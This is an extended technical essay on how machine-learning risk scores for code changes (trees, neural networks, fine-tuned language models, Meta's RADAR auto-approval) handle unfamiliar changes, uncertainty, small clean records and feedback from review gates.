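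The version of the regression that uses the language model's score as an extra feature has a similar default. If that score is missing, for instance because the language model took too long, Abreu and colleagues fill in the average score. If it took too long because the change was unusually large, the regression would treat the change's content as average.

An author's record can also stay with an account after the author behind it has changed. In the hypothetical regression, an edit to the error message would score 0.30 per cent if a newcomer made it and 0.15 per cent if the experienced engineer did. It would score 0.10 per cent if it came from an AI agent that had landed 100,000 changes under one account. If the company then replaced the agent's underlying model, the regression would still score the new model's changes using the old model's record.

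### Boosted trees

Prime Video's most accurate model was a set of boosted decision trees, built with the XGBoost library. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "more than 12 files?", and each route through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a number. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and converts the total into a probability. Trees can learn combinations that a plain logistic regression misses, such as a feature that matters only in large changes. On Prime Video's data, Kurup and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.846 for the trees and 0.145 for a logistic regression. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

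Two changes count as similar in a tree if they end up in the same leaf. The training algorithm sets each leaf's number from the past changes that reached it, and a new change that lands there gets that number however much it differs from them. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, each leaf must by default contain at least 20 training examples (*HistGradientBoostingClassifier* documentation). With that setting, even an entirely new kind of change shares a leaf with at least 20 past changes in every tree.

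Once a feature passes the highest threshold the trees test for it, further increases don't change the score. If no tree has a threshold above 300 files, a change to 301 files and one to 6,000 get the same score when their other features match. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* lists poor extrapolation as a disadvantage of the method, because its predictions are constant within each region. The invented regression would keep rising, from 2.6 per cent at 300 files to 10.5 per cent at 6,000, but that rise is no better founded, since it only continues a curve that fitted smaller changes. If the 6,000-file change comes from a renaming tool, the trees' lower score may well be more accurate.

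New kinds of change can also fall into gaps inside the range of the training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models predict in such gaps. For each dataset, a search algorithm found a connected region that was hard to predict from the remaining data, and two models were trained with that region removed. One was LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, and the other added up smooth functions of each feature and each pair of features. On all 22 datasets in the final comparison, both models were less accurate in the removed region than in an ordinary test. LightGBM lost more accuracy than the smoother model on 18 of them. The average difference was 0.25 in R², the share of variation that a model explains, but two datasets account for more than half of it. All the tasks were to predict quantities, and none concerned software, so the result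 is only weak evidence that trees may lose more accuracy than smoother models in missing regions.

Unfamiliar names are a separate problem. A feature such as "name of the service" has a fixed list of categories, and a new service isn't on it. Libraries differ in what they do next:

| Library | Rule for a value that training did not cover |
| --- | --- |
| scikit-learn | If a feature had no missing values in training, a missing value follows the branch with the most training examples |
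| H2O | An unseen category becomes a missing value, which also follows the majority if training had no missing values |
| XGBoost | An invalid category code counts as "not the chosen category" at each test |

*Missing Values*, a page of H2O's documentation, gives the rule that an unseen value follows the majority of the training data at a split. Suppose a tree separates payments and login from all other services. Of 100,000 past changes, 6,000 were to those two services and caused incidents at a rate of 0.6 per cent, while the other 94,000 did so at 0.14 per cent. A change to the new session-cache service gets the estimate of 0.14 per cent only because the group of other services is larger, as no evidence links the cache to that group. The larger group will often be the safer one, because few parts of a system are known trouble spots.

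XGBoost's *Categorical Data* advises against relying on such rules and recommends retraining the model, on the grounds that a new category represents a new type of data. As alternatives, it suggests training with an "unknown" category or mapping the new category to a similar old one. Retraining requires labelled examples, though, and there are none when the first changes to a new service arrive. Mapping the new service to an old one at least makes the assumed resemblance an explicit human judgement that others can question.

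### Neural networks and fine-tuned language models

A neural network learns its own features, the numbers that make up its representation, h. Its final layer is a logistic regression on h, so the log-odds are w · h plus a constant, where w is a list of weights. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the voting formula still holds, but it uses overlap between representations instead of overlap between hand-picked features. Any part of a new change's representation that doesn't overlap with any past change's representation adds nothing to the score.

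In practice, training usually adjusts the earlier layers too, and this determines which differences between changes remain in h. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the labels, and keeping two kinds of change apart lowers the loss only if it helps predict outcomes. If edits to error messages and edits to time limits have always been harmless, a network can give both the same representation without raising the loss. If the login team later makes a time-limit edit that causes an outage, h may no longer distinguish it from an error-message edit. The image classifier that placed dogs among the cats had lost distinctions in this way.

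There is also little information in the labels from which to learn distinctions. In information theory, the minimum average number of bits needed to record a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Of Meta's 855,282 training changes, 1,981 caused incidents, so p is 0.23 per cent and H(p) is about 0.024 bits. Recording the outcomes of all the changes could therefore take as little as about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. The text of the changes is much larger, but the model can learn which changes caused incidents only from the recorded outcomes.

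Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested in *ReDef* whether fine-tuned language models use the meaning of an edit when predicting whether it is defective. They collected 13,432 edits to single functions in 22 large C and C++ projects, and counted an edit as defective if developers later reverted it because of a fault. They fine-tuned four models on this task and then altered the inputs. For example, they swapped the labels for added and deleted lines, which turns an edit that adds a safety check into one that removes it. A model that had learned what makes an edit dangerous should do much worse on such inputs, but F1 fell only from 0.395 to 0.392 for CodeBERT, the most accurate model, and from 0.354 to 0.341 for Qwen2.5, the largest. None of the other alterations had a larger effect. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues, such as which words occur in the code.

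However, the models were not very accurate to begin with. About 24 per cent of the edits were defective, so a rule that flags every edit would have an F1 of 0.38. CodeBERT scored barely higher than that, and Qwen2.5 scored lower. Qwen2.5's result may mean only that it had learned very little. CodeBERT did learn something, since 31 per cent of the edits it flagged were defective, and what it learned still worked when additions and deletions were swapped. A larger model might react more strongly to the swap, since the largest in the study had about 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Meta's newest risk model.

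### Outputs far from the training data

If an input is far from the training data in the network's own features, two lines of research suggest different outcomes.

Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function in each. The outermost regions never end, so an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region. If t is the distance it has moved, the log-odds there are

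z = at + c

where a and c are constants. Unless a is 0, z grows without limit in one direction or the other, and the score approaches 1 or 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions there. For a risk score, this could mean near-certainty that a change is harmless.

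A good fit to the training data does not prevent large errors outside its range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with ten units on the squares of numbers between −1 and 4. Inside that range, its error was at most 0.27. Beyond 4, a network of this kind continues in a straight line while the square curves upwards, so by 10 the error would be in the tens.

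In experiments with images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. They traced this to the way networks represent unfamiliar inputs, which overlapped less with the directions to which the network's weights respond. The signal from these inputs therefore shrank from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and several types of network, but there were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the model, and the researchers could not say exactly when it holds.

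The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways an input can be far from the training data. Hein and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit, as a count of files can. Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content, such as sketches given to a model trained on photographs. A fine-tuned language model given unfamiliar code is probably closer to the second case.

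If a risk score did drift to a constant, the constant would be the base rate, and the effect would depend on the gate. In Meta's 2024 test, the half of changes that the best language model scored lowest contained 11.5 per cent of the incidents. Their average risk was therefore about 0.04 per cent, well below the base rate of 0.17 per cent. A change scored at the base rate would probably rank in the upper half. It would pass a gate that holds back the top 10 per cent, but it would not qualify for automatic approval at P5, P20 or even P50. This would happen to be useful for automatic approval, the newer use of low scores.

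A score that drifts to the base rate would look like any other, so it would also be harder to notice than an absurd score, which might prompt someone to investigate.

Neither finding applies when the network's representation doesn't distinguish a new change from familiar ones. If the representation places the change close to ordinary harmless edits, the change gets the low score those edits get. Detectors that use the same representation also miss that the change is new.

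### What reading the code can repair

The best counterargument is that a modern language model draws on more than the deployment record. Abreu and colleagues suggest that the code itself may carry the strongest signal of risk. A language model can recognise that an edit adds only a comment. It may also recognise a dangerous pattern that has never caused an incident at the company, because it learned from a vast amount of other code before fine-tuning. The login team's distributed cache is hardly new to such a model, since public code contains many others.

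Prime Video's data offers some evidence that a general-purpose model can recognise risky changes without being trained on a company's past deployments. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, each change's description, its measured features and some business context, along with six labelled examples, but did no further training. The model flagged roughly a quarter of all changes and caught 78 per cent of the risky ones. Of the changes it flagged, 16 per cent were risky, about three times the base rate. That is far worse than the trained trees, but most of this ability must have come from outside Prime Video's record, and much stronger models have come out since. The study does not separate familiar changes from unfamiliar ones, so it can't show whether the ability extends to unfamiliar changes.

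Fine-tuning a language model on a company's past incidents makes its scores depend again on the kinds of change the company has already seen. In Meta's test, the language models beat the regression only after this fine-tuning, which adjusts how much each thing the model recognises counts towards risk at that company. If the model recognises distributed caching but the company has never deployed any, the training labels don't show how much risk to add. Prompting a model for a score avoids this limitation, but Abreu and colleagues decided against it, partly because a model without a general scale of risk may give inconsistent numbers to different changes. A company can therefore choose between a score based on its own incidents, for the kinds of change it has seen, and a broader judgement that isn't based on them.

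Broad pretraining doesn't automatically make a model robust to shifts in its data, at least for tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models pretrained on large collections of other tables. The models predicted loan repayment, children's blood lead levels and voter turnout in groups that the supplied examples did not cover. All nine did worse on these groups than on familiar ones, with AUROC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. Models trained on real tables were somewhat more accurate overall, but their gaps were no smaller. The gaps are modest and none of these models reads code, so for language models the study shows little more than that pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness.

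Another way to reduce dependence on history is to leave out features about authors and past incidents. Kurup and colleagues did this so that their model could score a new codebase from its first day. Leaving them out also removes the false credit for a clean record. Lines added and deleted mattered little, and F1 was 0.848 without the features for the size of the change. But the model's trees still learned from past changes which kinds of code are risky. The model also averages its code measurements over all the files in a change, which dilutes the effect of one dangerous file among eleven harmless ones. The researchers tested it on held-out changes from the same collection of projects it was trained on, not on new codebases.

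However well a model reads a change, it can't account for information missing from its input. A model like Meta's, which receives only the change and its description, would not have received the database query that made Cloudflare's permissions change dangerous. An AI agent with access to the whole codebase could search for such queries, but it would then be reviewing the change, and its findings would depend on where it looked and how well it understood the system. Searching the codebase would not have revealed the load on Microsoft's gateways four months after a release.

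### What the explanations reveal

If a language model's score rests on surface cues, an explanation of the score might expose them. Liu and colleagues built a highlighting tool at Meta that uses the risk model's attention weights, which determine how much each piece of the input contributes at a given step. The tool takes the last layer's weights when the model produces its answer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention units, and combines them into scores for lines, blocks of neighbouring lines, and files. It then highlights the top few for the engineer.

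The 54 per cent hit rate for the top two blocks is one of several results from the same test against the lines that experts blamed for real outages:

| Highlighted part | Changes in which it included a blamed line | Average share of changed lines highlighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10 lines | 31% | 8% |
| Top block | 31% | 15% |
| Top 2 blocks | 54% | 26% |
| Top file | 50% | 42% |
| Top 3 files | 92% | 79% |

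The study compares the tool with no highlighting and gives no figures for random highlighting. If lines were highlighted at random, the chance of including a single blamed line would roughly equal the share of lines highlighted. By that rough standard, the top two blocks do about twice as well as chance, and whole files only slightly better. The paper also doesn't give the number of outages, but all but one of its coverage percentages are multiples of 1/26, so there may have been only 26. In that case, sampling error alone would be about 19 percentage points either side of the 54 per cent.

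Engineers who tried the tool sent 55 responses, of which 48 were negative. Some complained that it highlighted test files, automatically generated code or routine boilerplate. This fits the suspicion that the model relies on surface cues, though 55 self-selected responses are weak evidence. Engineers also complained that they couldn't tell whether a highlighted block had made the model consider the change more or less risky, because attention can count towards either answer. Liu and colleagues are working on ways to distinguish the two, and they don't claim that the highlights faithfully reflect how the model reached its score.

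Highlights can only mark lines in the change, so they can't point to a missing test or a fragile query elsewhere. Meta also designed the tool for changes the model has flagged as high risk, so the engineer sees no highlights when an unfamiliar change gets a low score.

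## What a low score does and does not show

Engineers usually take a low score as a reason to release a change with little further checking. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. This change scored in the lower half of the ranking.
2. Very few past changes in the lower half caused an incident.
3. This change is about as risky as those past changes were.
4. It will go through the same checks as they did.
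5. A risk that small is worth taking.

Meta's 2023 test supports the claim about past changes. Among the half of changes that its best language model scored lowest, about one in 2,600 caused an incident. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since a faulty change keeps the label 0 if nobody traces an incident to it.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much damage an incident would do, which the score doesn't measure. In training, a fault that locks a few thousand people out of their accounts gets the same label as a crash of 8.5 million computers.

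The claim that new changes get the same checks as past ones stops being true when a company uses low scores to skip human review, because people normally reviewed the past changes. This weakens the argument for both familiar and unfamiliar changes.

Treating a low score as a sign of low risk assumes that the new change is about as risky as the past changes it is compared with, and this assumption fails for an unfamiliar change. It is reasonable when an engineer rewords an error message, because the record contains thousands of similar edits. But when the login team first switches its service to the distributed cache, the record contains nothing similar, even if the edit gets the same score. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different rates, so its estimated risk depends on the group used. A risk model uses the group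 of past changes with similar features.

The switch to the cache may still be safe, and the score may be informative about familiar ways it could fail, but the rate of one in 2,600 is not evidence about new ones.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a toss, nobody can do better than even odds on heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili might also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would settle the question.

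The probability is one half in both cases, so you can't tell from the number alone which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. The same is true of risk scores. Suppose two kinds of change each have a 1 per cent risk (the figures are invented). Engineers have edited an old payments file 10,000 times and caused 100 incidents. They have never edited the new cache client, but they think there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes every edit cause an outage. If there is no flaw, the edits are harmless.

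| | Payments file | Cache client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the next edit causes an incident | 1% | 1% |
| Expected incidents in 100 edits, if nobody steps in | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident in 100 edits | 63% | 1% |
| Chance for the next edit, after one edit without trouble | 1% | 0% |

The source of the 1 per cent matters when the decision can wait. If someone has to decide immediately whether to release one edit, only the figure itself matters, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often make this argument for using a single probability. They reply that a decision-maker can often refuse, delay or gather information first. A deployment gate offers all of these options, since the company can hold the edit, test it or release it to a few servers. One trial would remove all the uncertainty about the cache client, whereas the engineers would learn almost nothing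 new from one more clean edit to the payments file.

The share of uncertainty that counts as chance also depends on the features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature, which makes the outcome look partly random, but that separate cleanly when a second feature is added. Software is much less random than a coin. The 100 payments edits that failed, out of 10,000, probably differed from the rest in ways that someone could have found in the code or in the state of the system. A model without that information treats their failures as chance.

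#### More records of the same kind

Collecting more deployment records can fail completely to fill the gap, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's example, the inputs fall into two regions, and all the training data comes from the first, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. In the second region, the outcome always equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, which has no effect on the training data. Someone predicting an outcome in the second region starts with even odds, and a billion more examples from the first region would not change those odds, though a single example from the second would reveal the bit.

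For the login team, edits to the old central database are like the first region, and edits to the cache are like the second. More years of database edits would improve the model's estimates for database edits but would give it no information about faults that only the cache can have.

Young also considers data in which a small share η of the examples comes from the second region. In that case, n examples help very little unless η is at least about 1/n, which means the sample has to be large enough that it probably contains an unfamiliar case.

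A single example is so informative here because Young's hidden bit fully determines the outcome, but single examples rarely are in practice. If 2 per cent of cache edits cause incidents, any one release of a cache edit will probably be clean. It would take about 150 clean releases to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence.

#### Asking the model for a second number

A model could in principle output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability, with the width showing how uncertain the risk estimate is. The distribution would be narrow around 1 per cent for the payments file and wide for the cache client. Such a model is hard to train because the record contains only a 0 or a 1 for each past change, not the change's true probability, so there is nothing to compare the width of the distribution with.

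Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, found that the loss functions proposed for such models don't reward a model for representing its lack of knowledge faithfully. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that a model therefore cannot learn to account for this kind of uncertainty by minimising its loss. Calibration can still support good decisions, under certain assumptions, when the uncertainty comes from chance. These results concern what a model learns from outcomes alone, so they don't rule out measuring unfamiliarity in some other way.

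### What a good average can hide

Meta's test set contained 181,052 changes, so about 90,500 were in the lower-scoring half. The best model placed 88.5 per cent of the 305 incidents in the upper half, which leaves about 35 in the lower half, or 0.039 per cent of the changes there.

Now suppose that 500 of the changes in the lower half were unfamiliar and that 2 per cent of these caused incidents. (Meta has published no such breakdown, so both figures are invented.) The lower half would then look like this:

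| | Changes | Incidents | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Familiar | about 90,000 | 25 | 0.028% |
| Whole lower half | about 90,500 | 35 | 0.039% |

The unfamiliar changes would be 72 times as risky as the others and would cause more than a quarter of the incidents, although they make up about one change in 180. The published result would not show this, because if the unfamiliar changes had caused no incidents, the total would have been 25 instead of 35. That difference of 10 is smaller than the sampling error on a count of 35, which is about 12 either way.

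The average does set a limit. If unfamiliar changes make up a share q of the lower half, their rate can't exceed the average rate divided by q, because they can't cause more than all of the incidents:

| Unfamiliar changes in the lower half | Highest rate that 35 incidents allow |
| --- | --- |
| 35 | 100% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 0.07% |

A low average is therefore good evidence about any large group of changes but very weak evidence about a small one. Unfamiliar changes are nearly always a small group, because frequent kinds of change soon become familiar.

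Even a perfectly calibrated model can score unfamiliar changes too low. If it gave every change in the lower half a score of 0.039 per cent, those scores would match the observed frequency exactly, but they would be too high for the familiar changes and about fifty times too low for the unfamiliar ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case rather than on average.

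A company might reply that it cares about the average. Meta (2025) describes its understanding of risk as imperfect and statistical, and argues that even this has been very useful. When thousands of changes land during what would once have been a freeze, the total number of incidents matters more than the risk of any one change. This is a good argument for using the scores, but it has two weaknesses.

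The average holds only while the mix of changes stays the same. If, for example, moving many services to the new cache raised the unfamiliar share of the lower half from 0.55 to 5 per cent, the average rate would more than triple, to 0.13 per cent, and the company would find out from the incidents.

The other weakness is that the low scores would steer reviewers away from the 500 unfamiliar changes, where their time would be unusually well spent. One in every 50 of those changes would cause an incident, whereas Meta's 10 per cent gate stopped about 140 changes for each one that caused an incident.

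### How little a clean record rules out

Companies often support automatic approval with a count of changes that caused no incidents. Suppose n changes of some kind all went well, and each had the same independent risk r. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest r that still gives a clean record at least a 5 per cent chance is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 clean changes the limit is about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. It takes about 7,500 clean changes to bring the limit down to 0.04 per cent, roughly the average for the lower half of Meta's test.

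Small samples require the exact formula. CrowdStrike had released four rules of its new type without trouble before July 2024, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent. That limit applies only to rules like the first four, all of which had a wildcard in field 21. The company had released no rules with a specific pattern in that field, so its record put no limit on their failure rate.

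Meta's test is also too small to establish that the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of changes, which a P5 threshold would select, are much safer than the lowest-scoring half. In the test set, that 5 per cent is about 9,050 changes, and Abreu and colleagues don't report how many of them caused incidents. Even if none did, the rule would put the upper limit on their incident rate at 0.033 per cent, only slightly below the average for the whole lower half.

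Smaller companies have far less data. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that 500 changes approved by AI at the marketing-software company Customer.io caused no incidents. That result is still consistent with an incident rate of up to 0.6 per cent.

Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, give a similar account of Vercel, the web-hosting company where they work. A language model reads each change and labels it high or low risk, and low-risk changes need no human approval. Engineers later reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel puts the upper limit on the revert rate for changes that skipped review at 0.6 per cent. There were too few reverts to show whether review makes a difference.

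Vercel's classifier labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. The company has tuned it to prefer false alarms to missed risks, and fixed rules send very large changes and edits to protected files to a person. But if a change is dangerous because of something outside the changed code, the classifier would find no evidence and label it low risk.

### Automatic approval at Meta

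The best evidence for trusting low scores comes from RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system that approves changes automatically at Meta. Adams and colleagues report that it had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The production incident rate for RADAR changes was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate was one third. RADAR operates at a far larger scale than the systems at Vercel or Customer.io, and other organisations are following. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source version that approves changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

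#### The layers

The risk score is only one part of RADAR. An AI-written change has to pass three layers of checks before it can land without human review:

- Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and changes that need additional reviews. The tool that produced the change must also have been through an approval process.
- The risk score must be below a threshold that depends on the source of the change.
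- A language model reads the change and sorts its contents into safe and risky categories. The safe ones include removing dead code, reformatting, and adding tests or log messages. Everything in the change must be in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A suspected bug, a security weakness or a substantial structural change sends it to a person.

An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

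The requirements vary by source:

| Source of the change | Score threshold | Record of past changes | Does an AI read each change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that makes a fixed, fully specified edit | None | None, but people approve the program once | No |
| Bulk edits that a language model writes | P20 | None for the individual edit; people vet the setup | Yes |
| Runbook without special approval | P20 | 60 days | Yes |
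| Runbook on the approved list | P50 | 60 days | Yes |
| Human author | P5 by default | None; the author must have a suitable role and on-call duties | Yes |

A runbook is a stored prompt that tells an AI agent how to make one type of change, such as removing dead code or simplifying complicated functions. To qualify, it must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, with few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed changes. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

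If a human-written change passes the checks, its author may land it immediately and get a human review afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review at all.

#### What the one-fiftieth figure supports

The figure is good evidence that the whole system rarely lets a harmful change through, for the kinds of changes it handles. It is much weaker evidence that the risk score is responsible, or that skipping human review does no harm.

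Much of the difference must come from which changes are eligible for RADAR. It handles routine work such as dead-code removal and formatting, while people review new features, structural changes and sensitive code. These two groups of changes would differ in risk no matter who reviewed them.

Measuring the effect of skipping human review requires knowing how often the same changes would have caused incidents with a human reviewer. Suppose other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17 per cent, so that RADAR's rate is 0.0034 per cent. If the rate with human review would also have been 0.0034 per cent, RADAR made no difference. If it would have been 0.0017 per cent, RADAR doubled the risk, and if 0.0068 per cent, RADAR halved it. All three possibilities fit the published result. Randomly assigning eligible changes to RADAR or to a person would distinguish them, but Meta did not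 do this, and Adams and colleagues list the lack of random assignment among the threats to their study's validity.

Experts at Meta reviewed the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This suggests that RADAR's approvals reduced safety very little, though the experts were judging in hindsight. Their finding also fits the idea that most faults that remain after filtering are hard to see in the text of a change.

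The role of the risk score is also unclear. Programs that make fixed edits bypass it, and at least one organisation within Meta sets its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score has practically no effect. In those cases, RADAR's results depend on the fixed rules and the language model. Adams and colleagues write that relaxing a threshold from P25 to P50 did not degrade safety. But their incident figures combine all 535,290 changes without separating those made before and after the switch, so they can't show whether the incident rate rose.

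The figure of one fiftieth is based on incidents per change that RADAR reviewed, and about 38 per cent of those changes did not land through it. If only landed changes could cause the incidents, and the rate for other changes is also per landed change, the ratio is closer to one thirty-first, which is still a very large difference.

#### What it implies for unfamiliar changes

The study gives no incident counts. At the assumed rate of 0.0034 per cent, there would have been about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes. If 500 of those changes were unfamiliar and each had a 2 per cent risk, as in the earlier example, they could account for 10 of the incidents. The rate for the whole group would still be one fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

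However, RADAR probably lets through fewer unfamiliar changes than a gate that uses only the score. The runbook's 60-day record is especially relevant because it shows how recent changes from the same instructions turned out, whereas a score-based gate assumes that a new change is as risky as past changes with similar features.

The more changes a clean record contains, the lower the limit it puts on the incident rate. By the rule of three, 500 clean changes in 60 days allow a rate of up to 0.6 per cent, while a runbook that landed 2,000 changes a day for 60 days without an incident would have a limit of 0.0025 per cent. Adams and colleagues don't say what minimum number of changes Meta requires. A runbook's record can also become outdated in the same ways as an author's, for instance if Meta replaces the AI model behind it or someone uses it on a part of the codebase it has never changed.

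The language model's review would probably stop the login team's twelve new cache files, because adding them is a substantial structural change. Its response to the one-line edit that switches on an untested code path is harder to predict. That edit changes how the system behaves, so the model has to assess whether it is correct and low-risk, and the text of the edit may not contain enough information to do so. RADAR's layers therefore protect better against novelty that is visible in a change than against novelty that depends on the rest of the system.

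### How gates alter the data that trains them

A risk model learns from outcomes, but those outcomes depend partly on how people responded to earlier scores. The simplest response is extra review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Meta of 15,794 changes that scored in the riskiest 5 per cent over five weeks. About half went through the usual process. The rest got an additional reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to land a change without approval from that reviewer or a top recommended reviewer.

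In the group with extra review, authors abandoned 13 per cent more changes, and 9.56 per cent more of the changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold (both relative increases). Reviewers also left about 6 per cent more comments. Because the assignment was random, the extra review very likely caused these differences. The trial did not measure incidents, so it doesn't show directly that the changes became safer. Paraspatki and colleagues treat the lower scores as confirmation that authors had reduced the risk, but a score can also fall for other reasons. For example, a longer test plan might lower it without improving the code.

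If extra review does prevent incidents, it changes the data used to train the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that edits to a fragile scheduling file cause incidents 1 per cent of the time under ordinary review and 0.25 per cent of the time with an extra reviewer. The first model correctly ranks these edits as high risk, so they all get an extra reviewer. A year later, the training data shows an incident rate of 0.25 per cent. A model trained on that data gives the edits a much lower score, so they no longer qualify for extra review and the rate goes back up to 1 per cent.

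The retrained model hasn't made a statistical error. It has correctly estimated

P(incident | features, the checks that such changes received)

The decision to skip those checks depends on a different quantity:

P(incident | features, lighter checks)

The two are equal only if the checks make no difference. For many routine changes, this may be nearly true. Before Vercel introduced automatic approval, people approved more than half of its changes without leaving a comment. For changes that reviewers often improve, a low score may partly reflect the reviewers' work.

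Adding the number of reviewers as a feature doesn't easily solve the problem. Engineers assign more reviewers to fragile parts of the system, so a model could learn that having more reviewers causes incidents.

Gates also remove labels. If a blocked change lands unaltered once the gate lifts, it gets its label a few days late. If the author reworks it, the label belongs to the new version, and if the author abandons it, there is no outcome to record. Lenders have the same problem with rejected loan applicants, because they never find out who would have repaid. At Meta, the missing examples are disproportionately changes that the model or a reviewer flagged as dangerous. If these include most of the early changes to a new architecture, the next model gets little data on that architecture.

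Automatically approved changes get labels, but a 0 is weaker evidence that a change is safe when fewer people have looked at it. A reviewer can notice a fault before it causes an outage, but if no one notices it, the change may keep its 0 for months. Adams and colleagues also warn that incidents can be hard to attribute when several changes land close together, and at its peak RADAR reviews 25,000 changes a day.

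The volume of routine changes also affects training. In Meta's 2024 method, the training set contained five harmless changes for every harmful one, so its size depended on the number of incidents. If a third of all harmless changes were automated clean-ups, about a third of the harmless examples would be too, leaving fewer examples of other harmless changes. The model would also learn to associate the clean-ups' shared traits with safety, so an unfamiliar change with those traits would get a lower score.

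RADAR has a partial remedy for automated changes. An incident breaks a runbook's 60-day record and can get the runbook permanently blocked, but this takes effect only after an incident and only for that runbook. Changes written by people have no equivalent safeguard, since they can qualify without any record of how similar changes turned out.

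## How scores hold up across time, projects and authors

A risk model in use scores changes more recent than the ones it trained on. These changes may also come from another team, and a growing share come from AI agents. Researchers have tested how well the scores work on changes from later months and, less often, from other teams. There is plenty of data about the changes AI agents make, but almost none about how well the scores work on them.

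### How fast a score goes out of date

McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied 37,524 changes made between 2011 and 2014 to two open-source projects, Qt (an application toolkit) and OpenStack (a cloud platform). They divided each project's history into periods of three or six months, trained a logistic regression on one period or on everything up to that point, and tested it on later periods. A year after training, the models' AUROC and calibration had both dropped considerably. Training on the whole history instead of a single period did not keep a model useful for longer. The importance of the features also fluctuated, so a model fitted in one period could over- or underestimate how much the size of a change would matter later. McIntosh and Kamei advised retraining on data from the past three months.

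Two replications posted in 2021 tested how much this result depends on the choice of projects and on the labels. Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, first repeated the analysis on the same data and got the same result. They then analyzed 218,342 changes made from 1996 to 2010 in four other projects (Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment). For these projects they replaced the regression with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and found no loss of predictive power over time.

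That conclusion is a little stronger than some of their figures support. In one example, a model trained on the half-year just before the test period had an AUROC of 0.73, and a model trained on data two years older had 0.69. Jahanshahi and colleagues still recommend constant retraining and giving recent changes more weight. They changed the projects and the type of model at the same time, so it is unclear from their study which made the difference. But they note that McIntosh and Kamei had found the same decline with random forests, which suggests that the projects did. Qt and OpenStack were evolving rapidly, and a score probably loses accuracy faster when the software changes faster.

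The other replication, *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2020), kept OpenStack but checked by hand the 1,880 bug reports behind its labels. McIntosh and Kamei had used a common heuristic that works backwards from a bug's fix to guess which change introduced it. Of the reports, 29.1 per cent did not describe a bug, and another 11.3 per cent described a bug with a cause outside the project's own history, such as a change to an external library or to the requirements. In all these cases the heuristic had wrongly labelled a change as the source of a bug. Removing the bugs with outside causes shifted AUROC by up to 16 percentage points and made it steadier, but the models still lost predictive power after a year, so bad labels do not fully explain the ageing in OpenStack.

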